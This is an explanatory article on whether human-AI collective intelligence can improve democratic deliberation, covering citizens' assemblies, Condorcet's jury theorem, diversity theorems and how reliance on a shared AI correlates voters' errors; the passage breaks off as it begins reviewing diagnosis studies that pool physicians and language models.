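# Human-AI collective intelligence in democratic decision-making: claims and evidence

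## What human-AI collective intelligence means and what it promises democracy

Human-AI collective intelligence is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, working together in a well-designed process, can reach better collective judgements than either could alone. Applied to democracy, the idea is that AI can help citizens think about and discuss public questions, find common ground and make themselves heard in large numbers, while people still make the decisions. It combines older research on what makes groups intelligent and on what makes democratic decisions legitimate. Interest has grown since ChatGPT brought conversational AI to the general public in November 2022.

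Collective intelligence is the capacity of a group to judge, solve problems or decide well. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) uses a broad definition from Flack and co-authors, who opened the journal *Collective Intelligence* with it in 2022. It covers any system whose members "collectively, but not necessarily cooperatively, act in ways that seem intelligent". Rivals can therefore form an intelligent collective, as buyers and sellers in a market do. Flack and co-authors add that the group is often, but not always, more intelligent than its individual members. The exception matters for democracy because a crowd can also do worse than most of the people in it.

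Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish collective intelligence from the "wisdom of crowds", though part of the literature treats them as one thing. The wisdom of crowds comes from pooling many independent judgements, often by simple averaging. Collective intelligence in the narrower sense comes from members responding to one another. Democracies rely on both, since elections pool separate choices, while jurors discuss a case before deciding. The review also reports evidence that some groups do well across a wide range of tasks, and that this general ability depends only weakly on the intelligence of a group's average or most intelligent member. It is instead associated with members' sensitivity to one another and an even spread of speaking time. If that is right, AI might change how intelligent a group is by changing how its members talk to one another.

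A human-AI collective, or mixed group, is a group in which people and AI systems produce judgements together. The usual argument for mixing them is that machines can process large amounts of information, while people bring context and responsibility. Cui and Yasseri require the group to perform at a level neither side could reach alone, so a mixed group that beats unaided people but loses to the AI working alone does not meet their standard. Lists of what AI cannot do go out of date quickly, so the argument needs rechecking as the technology changes. In 2024, for instance, Cui and Yasseri included the contextual and cultural nuances of language among the things AI could not interpret. Democracies also have a reason to keep people in the group regardless of skill, because people must live under the decision.

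### Deliberation, and why it is hard to have enough of it

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore describes deliberative democracy as a theory of what makes a decision legitimate, including in the eyes of those who lost. On this theory, a law has moral authority only to the extent that it results from public, inclusive deliberation among free and equal people, so counting preferences is not enough.

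The best-known institution built on the theory is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose members of the public by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. They then bring in experts, give the members time to discuss, and ask them for recommendations. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals over nine months. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly voted to decriminalise abortion, and two-thirds of voters supported the change in the 2018 referendum, close to the proportion in the assembly. *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (Landemore, 2023) cites a 2020 count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found close to 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens had worked on policy recommendations.

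An assembly of 150 still leaves out nearly everyone. James Fishkin of Stanford University, who devised a related format called the Deliberative Poll, treats this difficulty as part of a broader "trilemma". Supporters of democracy want political equality, so that everyone's view counts the same, as well as mass participation and deliberation, but familiar institutions deliver only two of the three.

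Millions of people can vote on a ballot proposition, and each vote counts equally, but Fishkin (2019) argues in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* that the procedure gives voters little reason to inform themselves or hear the other side.

The town meetings of France's Great National Debate are an example of participation and deliberation without equality. President Macron launched the debate after the Yellow Vest protests, and in early 2019 about half a million people came to some 10,000 local meetings, which were open to anyone. By Landemore's account, retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were overrepresented, while the lower-paid workers from the urban fringe who had started the protests were largely absent. The meetings had no facilitators to share out speaking time, and she observed the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race in the discussions.

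Citizens' assemblies and Deliberative Polls secure equality and deliberation, since everyone in the pool has a similar chance of selection and those selected talk at length, but they give up mass participation. Fishkin points out that the accuracy of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the country, so a few hundred people can represent a very large nation. Most citizens, however, still don't take part. Ancient Athens involved more of its citizens by rotating them through office, and Fishkin reports one historian's estimate that about a third served at least once on the Council of 500. But Athens had at most 60,000 citizens, far fewer than most modern countries.

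The trilemma is a pattern in how existing institutions behave, and no one has shown that escaping it is logically impossible. It persists because somebody has to organise, guide and translate the discussions and read what they produce, and citizens have to find the time to take part. AI promises to reduce the work of running discussions, but it does much less about the time citizens need.

### The case for AI, and the case for limits

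The AI in question is mostly the large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that can write, summarise and converse. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word, then train it further or simply instruct it to do a particular task. Earlier digital platforms could collect votes on short statements from very large numbers of people but made little use of the meaning of what participants wrote, whereas LLMs can work with the text itself. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) connect this ability to all three corners of the trilemma: AI might widen participation by handling more contributions than any human could read, protect equality by weighing them fairly, and improve deliberation by supplying trustworthy information. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, an AI that drafts statements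 of common ground, so they have a stake in the idea. They acknowledge that empirical, technical and theoretical work remains before AI can deliver these benefits.

Landemore makes the most developed argument for large-scale deliberation. She considers two designs. In one, very large numbers of volunteers meet in a single virtual space, and algorithms group their proposals and arguments so that a participant can survey them. In the other, which she finds more promising, a country runs a great many randomly selected assemblies and reshuffles their members between rounds, so that people meet an ever wider range of views. She rejects having an AI compute a policy platform from citizens' written opinions, because even a detailed snapshot of opinion would lack the exchange of reasons from which, on her theory, legitimacy comes.

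Landemore turns to AI because of the scale of mass deliberation. Putting all 67 million people in France through assemblies of 100 would take 670,000 assemblies. She thinks 10 to 15 per cent of the population might be enough to count as mass deliberation, though she admits this figure is somewhat arbitrary. Even 10 per cent would take 67,000 assemblies, each with several small groups, and every group would need a facilitator to guide the discussion without deciding its outcome. She argues that AI could do that work, and could also translate, check facts and cluster arguments. It could even do things no human staff could manage, such as tracking every conversation to detect when people have stopped hearing anything new.

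In the published version of the chapter, she answers the question in her title with "a qualified yes". She gives up the ideal of everyone deliberating with everyone, and she worries about an AI that picks up a toxic idea because it spreads fast and introduces it to other assemblies. In her 2023 essay she also grants that nobody had yet shown AI facilitators to be better than human ones. Her argument can still hold, because it only requires them to be cheap and good enough. The harder problem is the citizens' time, which automation does not reduce. The randomly selected French assemblies of 2019 met for about a day and a half, and at that rate 6.7 million participants would spend a total of some ten million days on a single round.

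*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez, Hechtlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes both opportunities and risks. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* illustrates the benefits with an online forum where thousands of people contribute and an LLM combines their contributions into a workable plan. Combining them this way also creates a risk. An LLM makes information quicker to retrieve but its origin harder to see, so that, according to a digest of the article, groups may believe they are building a consensus when they are repeating beliefs from an opaque or biased training set. This complicates the trilemma, because a tool that lets more people participate may also add views that none of them contributed.

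Parent (2026) argues in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process* that this is reason enough to keep generative AI out of the decision itself. Companies usually keep training data secret, so nobody can check what biases a model has absorbed. He argues that asking the model to explain itself does not help, because it produces the explanation a person would most probably give, which may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Officials can also use an opaque system to avoid responsibility. If they put a human "in the loop" to check its output, that person takes the blame for its mistakes instead of the people who installed it. Finally, even a machine that produced a perfect consensus would leave citizens without the experience of having worked it out together, which Parent thinks is what makes them trust shared rules.

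Better models and more open companies could weaken the objections about accuracy and secrecy, but the one about participation would stand however good the models became. Parent would still let AI help in the surrounding process by translating expert language into plain terms, asking contributors what they meant, and flagging contradictions for people to discuss. Many researchers would accept that division of labour. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), introducing the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise speak of supporting human deliberation rather than replacing it. The division is less clear when an AI chooses which twenty arguments out of two thousand an assembly will read, because that choice may determine the decision even though the assembly formally makes it.

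By contrast, Furlanis and Cerovac (2025) argue in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis* that fabricated video and mass-produced misinformation are outpacing citizens' ability to judge what they see, and that education, self-regulation by companies and government regulation have not kept up. They propose using more AI, in a close partnership where people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. They borrow two forms of this partnership from biology. In "weak" symbiosis, people and AI work together on particular democratic goals but could manage without each other. In "strong" symbiosis, neither could function in a democracy without the other, and Furlanis and Cerovac think societies should prepare for this. They want both sides to benefit and warn against parasitism, by which they chiefly mean technology corporations gaining political power at citizens' expense.

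The evidence for this proposal is thin, and it is presented as a change of perspective, not as a solution. Its main working examples are two tools that protect artists' pictures from AI imitation, a very different task from helping a citizen weigh a tax reform. Strong symbiosis also creates a problem, because citizens who cannot judge political information without an AI are badly placed to notice when the AI has become parasitic.

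### A framework built from practitioners' problems

De Liddo and colleagues approached the subject from the perspective of the people who run deliberations. Their framework, Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy, covers systems that structure dialogue so that a group's intelligence leads to democratic outcomes. It grew out of "contested collective intelligence", an idea that De Liddo, Buckingham Shum and a co-author proposed in 2012. In a dispute over a new road, disagreement is part of the problem itself, and a computer helps by showing who holds which position and on what grounds. This differs from a crowd guessing the weight of an ox, where disagreement is noise that averaging removes.

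The framework borrows three faculties that a collective needs to be intelligent from Gupta and co-authors' 2023 work on human-AI collaboration. Collective memory keeps arguments and evidence available after a meeting ends. Collective attention directs the group towards what matters. Collective reasoning connects and weighs the arguments. De Liddo and colleagues illustrate memory and reasoning with BCause, a platform where AI turns meeting transcripts into maps of arguments. They illustrate attention with DemocraticReflection, which lets an audience react to a live debate by tapping cards on a phone. At a panel on AI regulation with an audience of 25, it recorded a burst of taps on "It will not work" when the speakers turned to a proposed European directive on liability for AI. It also drafted a question about the ethics of community-generated data, which the human facilitator put to the panel.

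To find out what such tools should do, the team held five two-hour online workshops with 35 people from non-governmental organisations, advocacy groups and civic associations, as part of a European Union research project called ORBIS. They coded the transcripts, virtual sticky notes and poll results into themes and arrived at four "points of struggle":

- getting under-represented people into the process and making sure others hear them;
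- building enough shared understanding for participants to follow one another's viewpoints;
- showing clearly how a result came about and what effect it had on policy;
- connecting deliberations with existing tools and institutions, across languages and at larger scale.

Researchers and practitioners then worked through twelve imagined scenarios and narrowed them to six that seemed feasible. In one, a teenager named Alice joins an online discussion before a European Parliament debate and afterwards checks which of the group's points came up in the debate.

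De Liddo and colleagues propose a design framework and do not test its effects. The workshops are good evidence of what 35 people already committed to citizen participation find difficult, though De Liddo and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive. They make a stronger claim about the platforms, writing that collective intelligence is present when one can follow an idea from a face-to-face conversation into an argument map and on into a policy recommendation. But a platform designed to preserve that trail will show it whenever the software works, even if the recommendation is bad. To know whether the platform improved the group's judgment, one would have to compare the group with a similar one that did not use it. They leave such evaluation to future studies.

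### Five claims in place of one

The claim that AI improves democratic decisions is too vague for any experiment to settle. It contains at least five narrower claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What to compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate judgement | Mixed groups with people alone and with AI alone, on questions that have a known answer | The mixed group does no better than the stronger of the two |
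| Better discussion | Similar groups with and without AI support, on reasons given, knowledge gained and spread of speaking time | The tone improves while members give fewer reasons |
| Fairer representation | What each person thinks with what the AI's summary, statement or prediction attributes to them | Errors fall mostly on minorities or on people who write less fluently |
| Larger scale | The same process with dozens and with thousands of people | Quality falls as numbers rise, or nobody can check the output |
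| Greater acceptance | Reactions to decisions made with and without AI, among losers and outsiders as well as participants | Trust drops once people learn what the AI did |

Success in one respect is weak evidence of success in the others. A group's accuracy depends on its members' competence, meaning how likely each is to answer a question correctly, and on whether they err independently. Condorcet's theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, is encouraging only when members' errors are independent. Citizens who all consult the same model may each become more competent and still make correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong together. Many political questions also have no correct answer to check against. An experiment on factual questions can show that a group understands a pension system better, but not which generation ought to pay for it.

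Scale and representation can conflict. Tessler and colleagues note that it is already hard to evaluate a statement that an AI has distilled from 1,000 opinions, or even to be sure that the AI did not invent some of them. A system that aims only for wide endorsement may also drift towards short, bland texts that nobody objects to. That would be one form of homogenisation, a loss of variety in views, ideas or wording across people.

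Agreement is the result that most needs scrutiny. A group may converge because its members persuaded one another, or because of steering, a shift caused by the AI rather than by the members' own reasons. The vote count looks the same in both cases, and participants may be equally content with either.

### Where AI can enter a decision

Suppose a town has to decide whether to close its centre to cars. A resident may ask a chatbot about the plan at home before any meeting. The chatbot can explain the proposal and help the resident put a half-formed view into words, and it can also change that view. When residents meet, an AI facilitator can share out speaking time, translate, or ask a question of someone who has been silent.

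If the group wants a common position, an AI can act as mediator by drafting statements meant to express common ground, for the members to criticise and approve. If the town has also invited written comments and received several thousand, an AI can group and summarise them, and most councillors will read only the summary.

Residents then vote, and an aggregation rule turns their individual votes, rankings or ratings into one group result. Some researchers would also have AI predict how absent residents would vote, or speak on their behalf. The council still has to adopt or reject the result and defend it to the shopkeepers and drivers who lost. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

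## When pooling judgements should make a group more accurate

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority of moderately competent people can be far more reliable than any one of them. His jury theorem is still the best-known formal argument for trusting large groups. It depends heavily on people making different mistakes, so it matters whether they all consult the same AI.

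### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. Condorcet made two assumptions about the members. Each has the same competence p, and p is greater than one half. Their votes are also independent once the facts are fixed, so learning that one member got the answer wrong tells an observer nothing about whether the next one did. It follows that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and that this probability approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. (Theorists usually assume an odd number of voters, to avoid ties.)

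If three voters each have a probability p = 0.6 of being right, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right with probability 0.648, which is better than any single member. With 11 voters the probability is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98. It rises because the share of correct votes in a large group tends to be close to 60 per cent, and a majority needs only more than 50 per cent. By the same reasoning, if p is 0.4, a group of 11 is right only about a quarter of the time, and a very large group is almost certain to be wrong.

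*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) shows that if each of 100,000 voters has only a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. This would make any modern democracy practically infallible on yes-or-no questions of fact, which no democracy is.

Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the independence assumption. Suppose that late in 2007 a government asks a group of economists whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to one another. Their votes are still dependent because they have all read the same figures on the banks' balance sheets and interpret them with the same theories. If the figures are misleading, most competent economists will make the same mistake. Even bad weather that gave them all headaches would link their errors. After accounting for such common causes, Dietrich and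 Spiekermann reach the more modest conclusion that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

In a handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, the same two philosophers argue that independence and competence are in tension. People usually become better informed by drawing on sources that others use too, which makes their votes less independent. In Condorcet's original setting, discussion seems pointless because a large crowd is infallible without it, and it may even be harmful because it makes votes dependent. If large crowds are fallible, discussion and education become important again as ways to improve the evidence and reasoning that people share. An AI assistant that half the electorate consults is a common cause in the same sense as the economists' figures.

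### Why an average can beat the people in it

Groups also estimate quantities, and here the social scientist Scott Page relies on an identity called the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the group's average, which statisticians call the variance. Suppose three residents estimate what percentage of the cars entering their town centre are only passing through, and the true figure is 48. They guess 42, 51 and 57, which average 50. Their squared errors are 36, 9 and 81, with an average of 42. Their squared distances from the group's average are 64, 1 and 49, with an average of 38. The difference, 42 − 38 = 4, is the group's squared error, since its average is off by 2.

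If all three residents now ask the same chatbot and adopt its answer, 51, the average of their squared errors drops from 42 to 9. Two of them become more accurate and none becomes less accurate. But diversity drops to zero, so the group's squared error is also 9, more than double what it was.

The identity is algebraic and holds for any set of numbers, whether or not people guess independently, but it is less useful as advice. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Landemore for writing that an extra unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as an extra unit of average ability. Changing anyone's estimate normally changes both terms, so diversity cannot simply be increased on its own. If the third resident had guessed 75 instead of 57, diversity would have risen from 38 to 194, but the group's squared error would also have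 risen, from 4 to 64. Variety helps when errors fall on different sides of the truth and cancel. Romaniega acknowledges that Page himself has warned against simply choosing the most diverse group.

### Whether varied groups can beat the best individuals

Finding a good plan differs from estimating a number because members can build on one another's partial solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated this with computer agents that searched for high values on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths between 1 and 12, so one might check the points 1, 4 and 11 places ahead. It moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a team, each agent started where the last one had stopped, and the search ended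 when no agent could improve on the result.

Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual agents reached an average value of 92.56, while teams of ten random agents reached 94.53. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while random teams explored in more directions. The random agents were also nearly as skilled individually. In one representative run, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst scored 84.3.

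Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some agent can find an improvement, and that one agent is better than all the rest. Under these assumptions, if the pool of agents is big enough and the group sizes are suitably chosen, a random group from the pool outperforms an equally large group of its best agents. They summarised this as "diversity trumps ability".

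Landemore built an argument for democracy on this work. Nobody can predict the problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can tell which ways of thinking it will need. She argues that the easiest way to have them all available is to include everyone. In passages that Romaniega quotes, she concludes that cognitive diversity matters more than average individual ability, and that countries should replace elected representatives with randomly selected ones. The argument gives citizens' assemblies a justification besides fairness, which is that they should find better solutions.

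In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to nearly every part of Hong and Page's paper. She showed that their theorem is false as stated, because two solutions may be equally good, and agents can then move between them without making progress. Ruling out ties makes the theorem true, but in her view it is then trivial. The assumptions already guarantee that all the agents together reach the best solution and that the best agent alone sometimes fails. They also imply that many copies of the best agent do no better than one copy.

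The copies are essential to the proof. With six agents, Thompson explains, the comparison might be between fifty agents drawn by throwing a die and the best fifty from 10,000 throws, which would all be the same agent. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, whereas ten people would divide the work. She attributes the simulation's result to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

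Page replied that Thompson's counterexample violated a condition in his 2007 book, that some agent can always improve on an imperfect solution. Romaniega answers that the book does not word the condition that way. Another defender, Kuehn, proposed a tie-breaking rule, arguing that shoppers still choose when they are indifferent between an apple and an orange. Romaniega points out that such a rule only chooses between tied solutions and does not lead anyone to a better one. Requiring that somebody can always make a real improvement does save the theorem, but it also brings the assumptions very close to the conclusion, which was Thompson's main complaint.

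The simulation has held up better. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated it with teams of nine on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. They also answered the point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues assembled teams to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random ones, so coverage explains the result better than randomness does.

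But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the kind of problem. On a fully random landscape, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" agents are lucky rather than expert. When they smoothed the landscape so that neighbouring solutions had similar values, skill carried over from one problem to another. Beyond a certain smoothness, teams of the best agents narrowly beat random teams (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). When all agents were given a wider range of steps to choose from, random teams did better again. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes more sceptically that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

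This is too little to support a general case for including everyone. Landemore's argument also depends on members recognising a better proposal when they hear one. She holds that discussion filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed member can at worst delay the outcome. Romaniega thinks this assumes what she has to prove. In his variant of the model, one member who makes one solution worse can leave a group stuck in disagreement. He adds that the same framework, applied consistently, would favour a form of epistocracy, in which better-informed citizens have more power. However, he does not think the theorems are informative enough to settle the matter.

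The undisputed part of the model, that identical searchers get stuck in the same places, is still relevant to AI. A thousand people who take their ideas from one language model may explore few more options than one person would. It takes experiments to find out how much people's ideas converge when they use AI.

### How correlation shrinks a crowd

Statisticians can express the cost of shared mistakes as a loss of group size. Score each vote 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of a single vote. If n votes are independent, the variance of their average is v/n, so the share of correct votes varies less and less as the group grows. If every pair of votes instead has correlation c, the variance of the average is

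(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c).

The share of correct votes then varies as much as it would among n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent voters. At c = 0.1, this effective number of voters is 1,000/100.9, or about ten, for a group of a thousand. It is also about ten for a group of a million, because it can never exceed 1/c.

Relatively little copying can produce such a correlation. In a standard model of dependence, each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires each voter to copy the leader a little less than a third of the time. If a whole nation voted this way, its vote share would vary about as much as that of ten independent voters.

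Effective size describes only how much the vote share varies. How often the majority is right also depends on what happens to the vote when the leader is wrong.

### One AI that everyone consults

In an invented example, each voter working alone answers a factual question correctly with probability p = 0.6. Each voter has a probability w = 0.2 of instead copying the answer of one shared AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time. An individual's accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66, so every user has good reason to be satisfied with the AI.

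The group's accuracy has to be calculated separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong. When the AI is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. When it is wrong, everyone who copies it is also wrong, so each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A majority of 11 is right with probability of about 0.90 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Weighting the two cases by 0.9 and 0.1 gives about 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the same group without AI.

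In a very large group, by contrast, the share of correct votes settles near 68 per cent when the AI is right and near 48 per cent when it is wrong. Because 48 per cent is less than a majority, the group is right exactly when the AI is, which is 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, the group would almost never have been wrong.

| Number of voters | Majority right without AI | Majority right with the shared AI |
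|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 41 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1,001 | nearly 1 | 0.91 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.90 |

Cui and Yasseri's standard requires a mixed group to outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. In this example, only groups of roughly 20 to 55 voters meet it. Smaller groups would do better to accept the AI's answer outright, and larger groups would do better to ignore it.

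The danger begins at a definite level of copying. When the AI is wrong, a voter is right with probability (1 − w)p, and a very large group fails if this is below one half. Rearranging (1 − w)p < 1/2 gives

w > 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.6 the threshold is about 17 per cent. If the voters in the example copied the AI only 10 per cent of the time, each would still be right with probability 0.54 when the AI was wrong, and a very large group would almost always be right. For p = 0.7 the threshold is about 29 per cent, but for p = 0.51 it is only 2 per cent, so even a little copying can mislead an electorate that is barely better than chance. The threshold does not depend on the AI's own accuracy. A more accurate AI fails less often, but if voters copy it more than the threshold allows, its failures still mislead a large group. Karge's more general limit on the influence of an opinion leader gives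 the same threshold when there are two alternatives. Aksu (2026) makes the corresponding point in *Odds Law* that a shared cause of error keeps a group's error rate above some minimum, however large the group, if and only if it can push the members' accuracy below chance.

Such dependence would be hard to notice, and an analyst who only compared voters in pairs would probably see no cause for concern. In the example, the correlation between any two voters is only about 0.016. By the formula for effective size, even that limits the crowd to the equivalent of 62 independent voters, but that many independent voters with an accuracy of 0.66 would still be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The crowd is right only 90 per cent of the time because the AI's mistakes affect all the voters on the same questions.

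The example is unfavourable to AI in one respect, because it compares the AI's users with perfectly independent voters, who do not exist, as Dietrich and Spiekermann argue. People already share newspapers and party loyalties, so a large electorate without AI is not infallible either, and an accurate AI might replace a worse common source. It can also correct a group that would otherwise be wrong. If p were 0.45, a very large group would almost always be wrong without AI. With the same AI and the same amount of copying, each voter would be right with probability 0.56 whenever the AI was right, and the group would be right 90 per cent of the time. Whether a shared AI helps therefore depends on how accurate the public's judgement would be without it, which is hard to judge in advance.

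### Asking several AI advisers

One apparent remedy is to consult several AI systems. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider the ideal case of independent, equally accurate advisers. They compare the probability that the majority is right with the probability that the user sees a split, meaning at least two votes on each side. Both probabilities approach 1 as the number of advisers grows. With 20 advisers, each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999 per cent of cases, but the user sees a split in about 61 per cent.

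When advisers' accuracy, p, is 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. At lower accuracies, a split eventually becomes more likely as advisers are added. This happens with 6 advisers if p is 0.6, with 14 if p is 0.7 and with 32 if p is 0.75. The two events overlap, since a divided panel can still have a correct majority. The threshold is 0.8 because, with K advisers, the probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p))) to the power K, while the probability of near-unanimity shrinks like p to the power K. These rates are equal when 2√(p(1 − p)) = p, which gives p = 0.8.

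Disagreement among AI advisers therefore does not in itself mean that something has gone wrong, but users are right to trust a narrow majority less. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time overall, but only about 85 per cent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Sasahara and colleagues derive these results from probability theory and have no data on how people respond to a split. They propose experiments comparing different ways of showing a split, such as listing every verdict, or giving a single answer with an estimate of confidence and access to the full panel.

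Real AI systems are not independent of one another, so their agreement is harder to interpret. A user can't tell from a panel's unanimous answer whether every member is right or every member is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent advisers would. If the panel splits too rarely by that comparison, even after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, its members probably share errors.

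Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much such sharing limits the benefit of adding advisers. In their model, if each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation is 0.6, close to what they measured between language models from different families, even an unlimited number of advisers would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for one adviser. Their correlation is between hidden scores behind the votes, so it cannot be used in the formula for effective group size. A second opinion from another company's AI therefore helps, but much less than Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

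### When there may be no correct answer

All these results assume that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. It is compatible with any view about what makes an answer correct, except the view that the votes themselves do. Hong and Page's theorem also requires all the agents to rank the possible solutions in the same way. That is reasonable for engineers comparing engine designs, one of Hong and Page's examples. But Romaniega points out that in politics it conflicts with what the philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people persistently disagree about what makes a good life. Another philosopher, Gerald Gaus, argued that they also disagree about justice, and that there is no reason to expect them to converge on one proposal.

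For the town that is considering closing its centre to cars, whether the closure would reduce air pollution is a factual question, and Condorcet's theorem may apply to it. Whether cleaner air is worth the lost trade, or longer journeys for people who cannot walk far, is at least partly a question of values. If 55 per cent of residents would gain from the closure, 45 per cent would lose, and everyone votes in their own interest, the vote will accurately show which group is larger. That does not make closing the centre the correct decision, and neither would a higher turnout.

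Epistemic democrats, who value democracy at least partly because it tends to make good decisions, reply that their argument only requires some outcomes to be better than others by a standard independent of the vote, not a single right answer to every political question. Almost everyone, whatever their values, would count a famine or a banking collapse as a failure. Landemore therefore claims only that including everyone makes a group more likely to reach right, or at least better, answers. Disputes that sound like clashes of values often also depend on facts. A shopkeeper may oppose the car ban because they expect to lose customers, and that expectation may be mistaken.

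Some epistemic democrats also treat a vote as a judgement about what serves the common good. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention work by Grofman and Feld that takes this view, using Condorcet's theorem to explain Rousseau's general will. Unlike a statement of personal preference, such a judgement can be wrong. This lets the theorem apply to more political questions, but only if people mean roughly the same thing by the common good. Where they do not, the disagreement that Gaus describes returns in another form.

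Proceduralists hold that a democratic decision gets its authority from a fair process, such as one with equal votes and an equal chance to be heard. The strictest proceduralists hold that the outcome is right because a fair procedure produced it. Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude that notion of rightness from Condorcet's theorem, so a strict proceduralist can agree with the mathematics and still deny that it explains why the losers should accept the result.

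Epistemic democrats and proceduralists differ sharply over AI. If accuracy were all that mattered, the best rule for independent voters would weight each vote by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the voter's probability of being right. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time would then have about 5.4 times the voting power of a citizen who is right 60 per cent of the time. An epistemic democrat can object that the AI's record may not carry over to new problems, or that its errors are not independent of those of the citizens who use it. But whether these objections hold depends on how good the AI is and how widely it is used. A proceduralist would give the AI no vote however accurate it was, on the grounds that the vote belongs to the people who have to live under the decision.

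Pure proceduralism has its own weakness, since tossing a coin also treats everyone equally. Few people would want to settle the car ban that way, probably because they expect a vote to respond to reasons. Many theorists therefore care about both the process and the result. On this mixed view, a shared AI's accuracy on the factual parts of a decision can justify some loss of independence. The AI has no comparable accuracy on how to weigh clean air against trade, and it would be steering residents if it moved thousands of them in the same direction for no reasons of their own.

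## Whether mixed groups do better on questions with a known answer

Researchers can test a mixed group most easily on questions of fact, because they can check its answers. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two possible results. Human augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Human-AI synergy means that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone, which is the standard Cui and Yasseri set for a mixed group. If residents forecast traffic correctly 60 per cent of the time, the AI 80 per cent and the two together 75 per cent, there is augmentation without synergy. A council that cared only about accuracy would then use the AI's forecast alone.

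### Pooling diagnoses from physicians and language models

Some of the best evidence for synergy comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals and students practise on vignettes, written cases that give a patient's symptoms, records and test results. Each vignette's author supplies the correct diagnosis, and an expert panel vets it before anyone attempts the case. The study used 2,133 vignettes and 40,762 diagnoses from qualified physicians, most of whom were still in specialist training. The researchers also gave these vignettes to five LLMs (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) and asked each to rank its five most probable diagnoses.

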